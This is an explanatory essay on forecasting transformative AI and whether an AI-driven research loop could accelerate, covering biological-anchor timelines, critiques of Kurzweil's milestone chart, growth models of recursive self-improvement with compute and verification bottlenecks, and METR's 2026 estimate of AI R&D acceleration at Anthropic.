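GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The anchors therefore ranged from about ten times to more than 10¹⁷ times that amount. Cotra weighted each anchor, then forecast how fast companies would increase their spending, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing required. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, her model put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

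### Yudkowsky's objection and the record so far

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 with a long imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and in its subtitle he calls the method "The Trick That Never Works". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Chalmers calls human-level AI. The dialogue opens with Moravec, who predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other will need. He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concluded from this that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

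The objection is strongest against the evolution anchor. Natural selection tries out variants and keeps those that reproduce. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates for every adjustable number whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. Nothing suggests that these two searches should need the same amount of computing. Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it already makes this point, and that they value the anchors more as bounds than for picking a year. If evolution produced intelligence through a very wasteful search, a better search should need less computing.

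That reply works only if developers know what to search for. Someone with 10⁴⁵ operations and a hopeless design would still get nothing, so engineers who don't know what to build might need more computing than evolution used, which would make the anchors' date too early. Yudkowsky expected the date to be too late. He argued that if current methods were going to succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method before then.

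*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 follow-up, finds that Cotra closely predicted how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but was wrong about algorithms. She expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to a 2025 review by John Crox, which uses Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year.

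Most of the error came from Cotra's reliance on one study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

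When Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. The retrospective notes that this fits current expectations, but the match should not count as a successful test, because expectations in 2026 are still opinions about when AGI will arrive, and the people who hold them have watched the same growth in computing that Crox fed into the model.

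Developments since GPT-3 do count against the lowest anchors. The computing used in training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, so it would have passed the human-lifetime figure, which is ten times what GPT-3 used, within about two years. This did not produce a machine with all of an adult's abilities. The retrospective also rules out the version of the brain-like network that learns from lessons a few seconds long, because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and have progressed to tasks that take hours.

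The retrospective also reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network that learns from lessons lasting hours to days. It leaves open whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky that her highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. Growth in computing and in algorithms moved the date, and that growth can't be estimated from biology. At the actual rate of growth, even a thousandfold error about the brain shifts the date by only three years. But if growth stalled, the same error could matter enormously, since a thousandfold shortfall might then last for generations.

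The blogger Nostalgebraist had similarly complained that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He was wrong about which input mattered most, but he did mention in passing that readers should distrust the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it treated such inputs as fixed numbers instead of ranges. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a wide range, her results would have included a larger chance of an early date.

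On Yudkowsky, the retrospective finds that no new method has overturned deep learning and that progress has mostly been smooth enough to measure. It credits him with expecting AI before 2050. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or another method would replace it, and the first now looks more likely.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart shows the pace of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against how long the next one took to follow. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the next event on the chart, the arrival of complex cells, but only fourteen years passed between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that runs from biology into technology without a break. Kurzweil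 takes this as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

The choice of events can produce the same line even if change isn't accelerating. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then nine tenths of the age of the event that begins it, so plotting the gaps against the ages on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, whatever the events were. Most people divide up the past in roughly this way, because they know recent history in detail and remote history in outline. They would list the Web as a separate event, for example, but a comparable change among bacteria two billion years ago would have left little trace and would interest few readers.

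Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because the gaps between recent events on the list have to be short. If an event happened ten years ago, the next one on the list came at most ten years later. A chart made in any period would therefore appear to converge on that period's present. A scholar in 1500 who knew the history of life could have ended the list with gunpowder, printing and the voyages to America, and the line would have pointed to a singularity in about 1500.

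Kurzweil anticipates the charge that he chose convenient events, so he combines fifteen lists, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same trend. But Theodore Modis, the physicist who had assembled the data, rejects this defence in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), saying that the lists were not all independent. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he also added the dates to a list that a Nobel laureate had supplied without them. Only Sagan's list both came with dates and covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the Internet. Even fifteen independent lists would not have answered the charge, because their compilers would all have looked back from the late twentieth century.

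Despite these objections, technology plainly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. Kurzweil's comparison of brains and computers does not depend on a choice of milestones. He says the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, whereas computing capacity roughly doubles every year. This is good evidence that engineers work faster than natural selection, but it does not show that biological evolution and technology follow a single curve. Kurzweil also warns that neither brain size nor computing capacity alone determines intelligence.

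Modis also disputes what the curve would mean if it were real. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off. In the standard formula,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of M, and α sets the steepness. Until the S-curve reaches about 13% of the ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by less than 15%, so a forecaster with rough data could easily mistake one for the other.

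This is a sound warning against extrapolation, but Modis goes further and claims to know roughly where the ceilings are. He estimates how far below its ceiling a trend was when it began to seem explosive. His estimates depend on when he thinks the explosion became noticeable, the same kind of subjective judgement he criticises in Kurzweil. In 2006, he estimated that world population was at 28% of its ceiling when its explosion began if that was in about 1950, and at 8% if it was in the seventeenth century. His S-curve forecasts have also gone wrong. In 2012, he wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use it.

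His argument was stronger when he worked out that, if the milestones really followed an exponential, there would have been more of them in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. The twentieth century brought antibiotics, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the computer, and even someone very impressed by the AI of 2025 would struggle to list a greater number of comparable events from that year.

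### From ape to human

Yudkowsky bases an argument about how fast AI might improve on a single biological case, the evolution of humans. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third as large as a human brain and has much the same overall plan, yet only humans have built cities and sent rockets to the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that natural selection kept favouring larger brains among our ancestors for millions of years, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy. This would have been unlikely if each addition had brought much less benefit than the last. If modest changes to a brain can bring such large gains, modest changes to an AI system might do so too. Vinge says he has "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, and the one he gives is also the rise of humankind.

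The human brain's design differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's, but the change took a long time. A human brain is roughly 1,000 cubic centimetres (about 60 cubic inches) larger, which takes about six million years at Kurzweil's rate of one cubic inch per 100,000 years. The comparison is therefore relevant to how much a given improvement might achieve, but it doesn't settle how long each improvement takes to find.

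It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the brain itself. Humans learn from one another well enough that each generation can build on earlier discoveries, a process called cumulative culture. Kurzweil's own account places the origin of our species about a quarter of a million years ago. Agriculture and writing appeared only near the end of that period, although people had brains about as large as ours for most of it. The engineers of the Apollo programme differed from those earlier people mainly in having more discoveries to build on. Chollet's point about children who grow up in the wild suggests that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is much smaller when the human grows up without any culture.

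Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can answer that chimpanzees accumulate so little culture because of their brains. They can say that a small biological change still had an enormous effect because it started a process that ran for thousands of generations. This may well be right, but cumulative culture can start only once. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written, so they begin with much of the knowledge that early humans had to build up. AI systems might still gain from sharing discoveries among thousands of copies faster than people can, but the history of apes does not show how much.

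The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered another explanation in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and a talent for engineering did little to help them do so. Simple changes might have made them far better at engineering, but selection did not favor those changes. When selection began to favor such talents in our ancestors, the talents improved quickly because the easy improvements had not yet been made. AI companies look for useful abilities at every stage, so they should find most easy improvements early, which would make sudden leaps less likely.

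Christiano's argument is weaker where companies optimise for something other than the ability that matters. Most of a language model's early training rewards it for predicting text, and a developer who tests mainly for coding or mathematics could miss a simple change that makes a model much better at choosing research directions. If small changes often bring great leaps, capability should jump at unpredictable moments as developers enlarge and adjust their models, whereas on Christiano's view it should grow more steadily. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes mostly steady trends, with one bend around 2010 in the size of training runs and another around 2024 in the length of tasks that AI can do. This favours Christiano so far, though it does not rule out a later jump.

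### What an existing brain proves

Brains are excellent evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and uses less power than many light bulbs, yet it does everything that people do with their minds. Unless its abilities depend on something about living matter, as Penrose's view might imply, engineers are trying to produce a kind of intelligence that has already evolved.

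Carlsmith compares studying the brain to planning a bridge when only one other bridge crosses the river. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not whether a better design could use fewer or how long an inexperienced builder would take to learn the trade.

Evolution's success is weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to create than Chalmers suggests when he argues that engineers with foresight should create it faster than a blind process did. Any beings who ask how intelligence arose will find that it arose on their own planet, even if the same process failed on a trillion others. The fact that we evolved is therefore compatible with our having been extremely lucky.

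Even a complete map of a brain's connections may not be enough to build a working copy. Scientists have had such a map for the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

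## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but Chalmers's third premise requires that, once machines do the research, each gain in their ability brings another at least as large, for many rounds. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may come close to the human level, and doubts only that the growth would last.

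### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Many defenders of the argument therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Thorstad recalls a model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population did grow extremely fast for much of the twentieth century, but the United Nations projection he cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion.

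Thorstad thinks defenders of such a strong claim need strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it. First, good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Second, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Third, physical limits can constrain progress, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Fourth, better inputs bring less than proportional gains. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

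Thorstad argues that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains would stay proportional after many rounds of improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design machines.

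Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in step with the system's intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. He supports this with Moore's law, which he treats as a doubling of capacity every 18 months from roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also finds Bostrom's other reasons weak, because some describe real but limited improvements, such as training on the whole Library of Congress, and others are only possibilities, such as a single software insight that leads straight to superintelligence.

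Thorstad's figures refute Bostrom's assumption, but they don't show that a loop would fade. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while an 18-fold increase in research is about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. Although ideas became much harder to find, progress would have sped up if the chips had been doing the research and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research. Real chips didn't do the research, and making them requires factories as well as ideas, but the example shows that diminishing returns alone don't stop an explosion. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the supply of research grows.

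The evidence about performance again depends on the choice of scale, since each 400-point gain on chess's Elo scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Thorstad is more convincing about duration. He argues against growth across many orders of magnitude, and allows that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Nearly everything he says is consistent with a period of acceleration that lasts a few years and then ends.

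### The standard growth model

Economists can state the disagreement exactly with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. Let R be the amount of research input. Then:

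growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.7, doubling the research input makes progress 62% faster rather than twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. Each doubling of A slows further growth by 29% if β = 0.5 and by half if β = 1.

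Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research it does. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. In all the cases below, λ = 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months.

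| β | r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1 | 0.7 | 39 months | 182 months |

A loop that fades can still matter a great deal. The fading loop in the last row completes ten doublings in 15 years, which makes software about a thousand times as efficient. With β = 1, a human staff of constant size would need more than 500 years to do the same work.

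In the first row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months, because the formula sets no minimum time for a round of research. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each doubling needed a newly trained model and training took at least three months, the first six doublings would take as long as before, but each later one would take three months. Twenty doublings would then take 68 months instead of 43, and growth would settle into an ordinary exponential. Growth could still accelerate without a mathematical singularity, since Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

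### Loops that speed up and then fade

The exponents need not stay constant. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, similar to the number of people whom each carrier of a disease infects:

R_AI = χa/σ

The gain a measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if R_AI is above 1, but its effect dies away if R_AI is below 1. In the simple model above, a is λ, σ is β and χ is 1, so R_AI is the same as r. If only 60% of the gain reached the next system, the first row's 1.4 would fall to 0.84 and the loop would fade. A company could therefore have excellent AI researchers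 and still lose the acceleration because it takes too long to check their work or can't use most of it.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff doesn't change R_AI, because it speeds up the feedback but also uses up easy ideas faster. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop sustains itself. Development time also limits growth, because an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R_AI in each development cycle, however large the research effort.

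Burtsev also assumes that any one approach to AI has a frontier, and that progress gets much harder near it. He places AGI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way there, and he assumes each cycle of the self-improvement loop takes six months.

| Gain (a) | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
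| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The first row uses recent surveys of experts to place AGI in 2050. Burtsev chose the other inputs to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts. Even a loop far too weak to sustain itself, with R_AI never above 0.18, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, the loop stops amplifying improvements before AGI arrives, but it still saves about 71 years in all. A new approach to AI could move the frontier outwards and start another period of amplification.

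Cunningham and colleagues explain that a "growth spurt" can also end because the possible efficiency gains are limited. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of computing, the total computing needed for training can fall by at most half. Individual programs also have limits. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can at most double its speed, however many AI systems work on it.

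A loop can also run through several companies. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements, neither can sustain acceleration alone. But if each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of laboratories goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while a more secretive group takes 6.1 years despite greater research effort. He chose the strength of the links, so this doesn't show that openness would have that effect in practice. Still, measurements from a single company could miss a loop that runs through the industry.

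### Estimates of r

If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Both are hard to measure. Developers can now train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about 700 times less training than in 2019, which is an improvement of roughly 2.5-fold a year. But the rate for a small old model may differ from the rate for the newest ones, and estimates range widely. Cunningham and colleagues take research input to be growing about threefold a year, since both the staff of the leading companies and the stock of AI chips have grown at roughly that pace. Dividing the published estimates of efficiency growth by that figure, on a logarithmic scale, gives:

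| Estimated growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (early training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold a year (early training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold a year (early training, Epoch AI's estimate from 2024) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold a year (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold a year (all stages, Epoch AI's estimate from 2026) | 2.1 |

These values lie on both sides of 1, and nobody has shown which of them applies to research that AI does alone. People who accept the same model can therefore expect the loop to fade quickly if they use the lowest value, or to speed up strongly if they use the highest.

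The estimate of r depends just as much on how research input is measured. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that progress has probably outpaced effort. That would put r above 1. But researchers also had far more computing power for their experiments, which a headcount leaves out. For example, suppose that efficiency triples each year while staff doubles and computing power grows 3.3-fold. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.6. If staff accounts for a third of research spending and computing for the rest, a weighted average gives an r of about 1.1. An estimate based on headcount can therefore overstate how productive human researchers are, and so how productive AI researchers would be without extra computing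 power.

All these estimates also come from years when human effort and computing grew together. Nobody has observed what happens when the number of AI researchers explodes while the number of chips stays fixed, so researchers have to extrapolate.

### Computing power

A team of AI researchers may think of a thousand experiments in a day but have only enough chips to run ten. According to one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest went to experiments. If progress depends this much on experiments, adding researchers without adding chips may help little.

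The worked cases change substantially if research input depends one third on researchers and two thirds on computing for experiments, so that R is proportional to L^(1/3) × E^(2/3). If L grows with A while E stays fixed, doubling A raises R by only 26%. The loop with β = 0.5 then takes about 158 months for ten doublings instead of 35, and each doubling takes longer than the last. It would speed up only if r were above 3.

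This calculation assumes that extra researchers always help a little, however many there already are. Whether they would depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose that researchers and computing have equal weight, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research input rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it. The elasticity is higher if researchers can replace experiments with more careful thought, and lower if they soon have to wait for experimental results.

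In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on the staff and computing of leading AI companies to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers. When the price of computing falls relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should use much more computing per researcher, while one that needs both should change its mix little. In their baseline specification, which treats all research computing alike, they found that researchers and computing are substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their other specification counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest current models. Because those models kept growing, the same chips could run fewer such experiments. With this measure, they found that researchers and computing are complements, which makes a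 bottleneck likely.

The choice between the two depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, doubling software efficiency also reduces the computing that experiments need, which removes part of the bottleneck. If ideas often fail when developers scale them up, the company needs large experiments, and the baseline specification is too optimistic. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

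The supply of computing power can also limit training itself. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some new methods work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping entirely until developers have enough computing power to use them. But the pattern may partly reflect what researchers looked for. They expected to have more computing power each year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed amount. AI researchers with no new chips would have a strong reason to search for such methods.

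In reality the stock of chips isn't fixed, because companies sell the use of AI and buy more chips with the money. This slower loop through the economy might sustain acceleration when software alone could not. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it by itself. Factories and power stations take years to build, so an explosion that had to wait for them would leave far more time than one that needed only software.

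### Training data and judging results

An AI company also needs data to train its models. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that AI researchers could generate most of this data, especially for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He expects them to find methods that need much less data, because human brains prove that such methods exist. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

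Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the data needed for AI research itself mostly doesn't exist yet. Nobody has written down everything that experienced staff know about choosing experiments or running a huge computer cluster. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed expects that collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI companies, says experts are already scarce. He says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" for exercises in defending models against malicious instructions.

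Davidson's point about brains doesn't show how soon anyone will find such methods. Reed's argument applies better to skills that people learn on the job than to methods that AI can test on a small network overnight. AI research includes both, so a lack of data seems more likely to slow some parts of the loop than to stop all of it.

Checking the results could be the slower part. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes measurable work almost free, the limit on economic growth becomes "human verification bandwidth", people's capacity to check what machines have done. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but testing a new network design in a large model may take weeks of training. If people also have to decide whether an improvement is real, their working hours limit the loop further. Slow checking is one reason the fraction χ in Burtsev's formula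 could fall as AI produces more ideas.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to calculate how far better judgement can speed up discovery when testing takes time. One researcher picks the best available idea 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and each otherwise picks at random. The first can make discoveries at most nine times as fast as the second, however rare good ideas are, because both have to wait for the same tests. In a simulation, even a researcher with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each took one.

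Luuk assumes that intelligence improves only the choice of which idea to test. A better researcher might also design a test that rules out twenty ideas at once, or predict the result from a smaller experiment. The limit of nine therefore applies to his model rather than to research in general. But the model shows why a loop could run much faster in software than in chip manufacturing, where a test may require a new production run.

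Fast checking might instead speed up only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the ones that help AI improve algorithms. Models might improve faster and faster at optimising code and proving theorems while their ability to manage a hospital improved at the usual pace. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. Its best students might well learn other hard jobs quickly, but the country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to respond to AI as mathematics did, because both contain many easy discoveries for an extremely persistent system. Even if he is right, that would show only that narrow capabilities would accelerate.

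### Whether today's loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use these ideas to work out how much AI progress would have to speed up research. They set r at 1, so the loop keeps its pace only if every doubling of software efficiency also doubles research input. In Epoch's data, doubling the computing used in training raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research input, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

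Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the earlier model's time hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% needed to sustain acceleration. They conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough, though they call the calculation very rough.

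The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In the next table, a loop strength of 1 means that growth neither speeds up nor slows down. Each row after the first changes one or two of the original assumptions. Where researchers' work counts for a third, the figure comes from an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

| Assumptions | Loop strength | How much stronger it would have to be |
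|---|---|---|
| r = 1; staff four times as productive; all of it counts as research input | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| The same, but r = 2.1 | 1.2 | Already strong enough |
| r = 1; staff twice as productive; all of it counts | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| r = 1; staff four times as productive; their work counts for a third | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| r = 1; staff twice as productive; their work counts for a third | 0.09 | 10.7 times |

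The second row doesn't fit the other data well. It assumes that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If the computing used for training also grows four- or fivefold a year, the best ECI score should rise by about 25 points a year, but the observed rise is about 15. If efficiency instead grows threefold, the expected rise is 16 to 18 points, which is much closer. The lower rows have better support, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

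Naam claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, as in the last two rows. His range is therefore reasonable if human work is about a third of research input and r is near 1, but too pessimistic if AI could also replace many experiments. He also argues that increasingly autonomous AI would still face diminishing returns, and that a runaway would need accelerating returns. That requirement is too strict if he means that new ideas would have to become easier to find. In the first worked case, ideas become harder to find with every doubling, but the loop still speeds up because the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

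The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit costs more than the last, and their model implies that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, but both the explosive and the fading cases assume that. To establish that the loop would fade, they would also have to show that β exceeds λ or that computing is a firm bottleneck.

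Their point about cost also depends on the unit of progress. Suppose that research spending triples every year at constant prices, and the best models gain 15 ECI points a year. The price of a point then triples each year. If software efficiency also triples each year, r is exactly 1, and a loop run entirely by AI would neither speed up nor fade, even though the rising price of a point suggests severely diminishing returns.

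Past averages may also mislead, because the strength of the loop can change. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could do almost none of their work. The fourfold gain over 16 points may have been just as uneven. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight all of it, the recent return would be about 17% per point, slightly above the 15% the calculation requires.

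## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

AI companies publish figures on how much code their models write and how much time their staff think AI saves them. But a forecaster of an intelligence explosion needs to know how much faster the models themselves are improving and whether that pace keeps rising. AI can write most of a company's code without saving its researchers much time, save them time without speeding up progress much, or speed up progress once without setting off a continuing acceleration.

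### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This share doesn't show how much time Claude saved, because people still have to decide what a program should do and check that it does it. If an engineer spent a fifth of her day typing code, an AI that typed all of it instantly would make her only 25% more productive.

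The quantity of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is worth as much as it used to be, Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he considered. For example, if research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times as much code produces about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

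The assumption about the value of each line is the doubtful one. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her output of code, because even instant coding would only double the time she had for her other work. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken up at least seven eighths of her time. So either people can replace some of their other work with extra code, or many of the extra lines are worth less than the old ones. As an example of the second possibility, a reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong says his team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

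Even if researchers are twice as productive, progress may not be twice as fast. A team that finishes its code on Monday instead of Friday still has to wait for a three-week training run. And if a company doubled its pace of progress and stayed at the new pace, its progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and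 AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
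| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers, and gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its scores might be the better guide. Which explanation is right matters a great deal, because a rate 1.4 times as fast brings 1.4 years of progress at the old rate each year.

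The estimate for Anthropic also depends on models that the public can't use. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card (the document it publishes with a new model) gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that the new internal models raised this to 1.9. He adds that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

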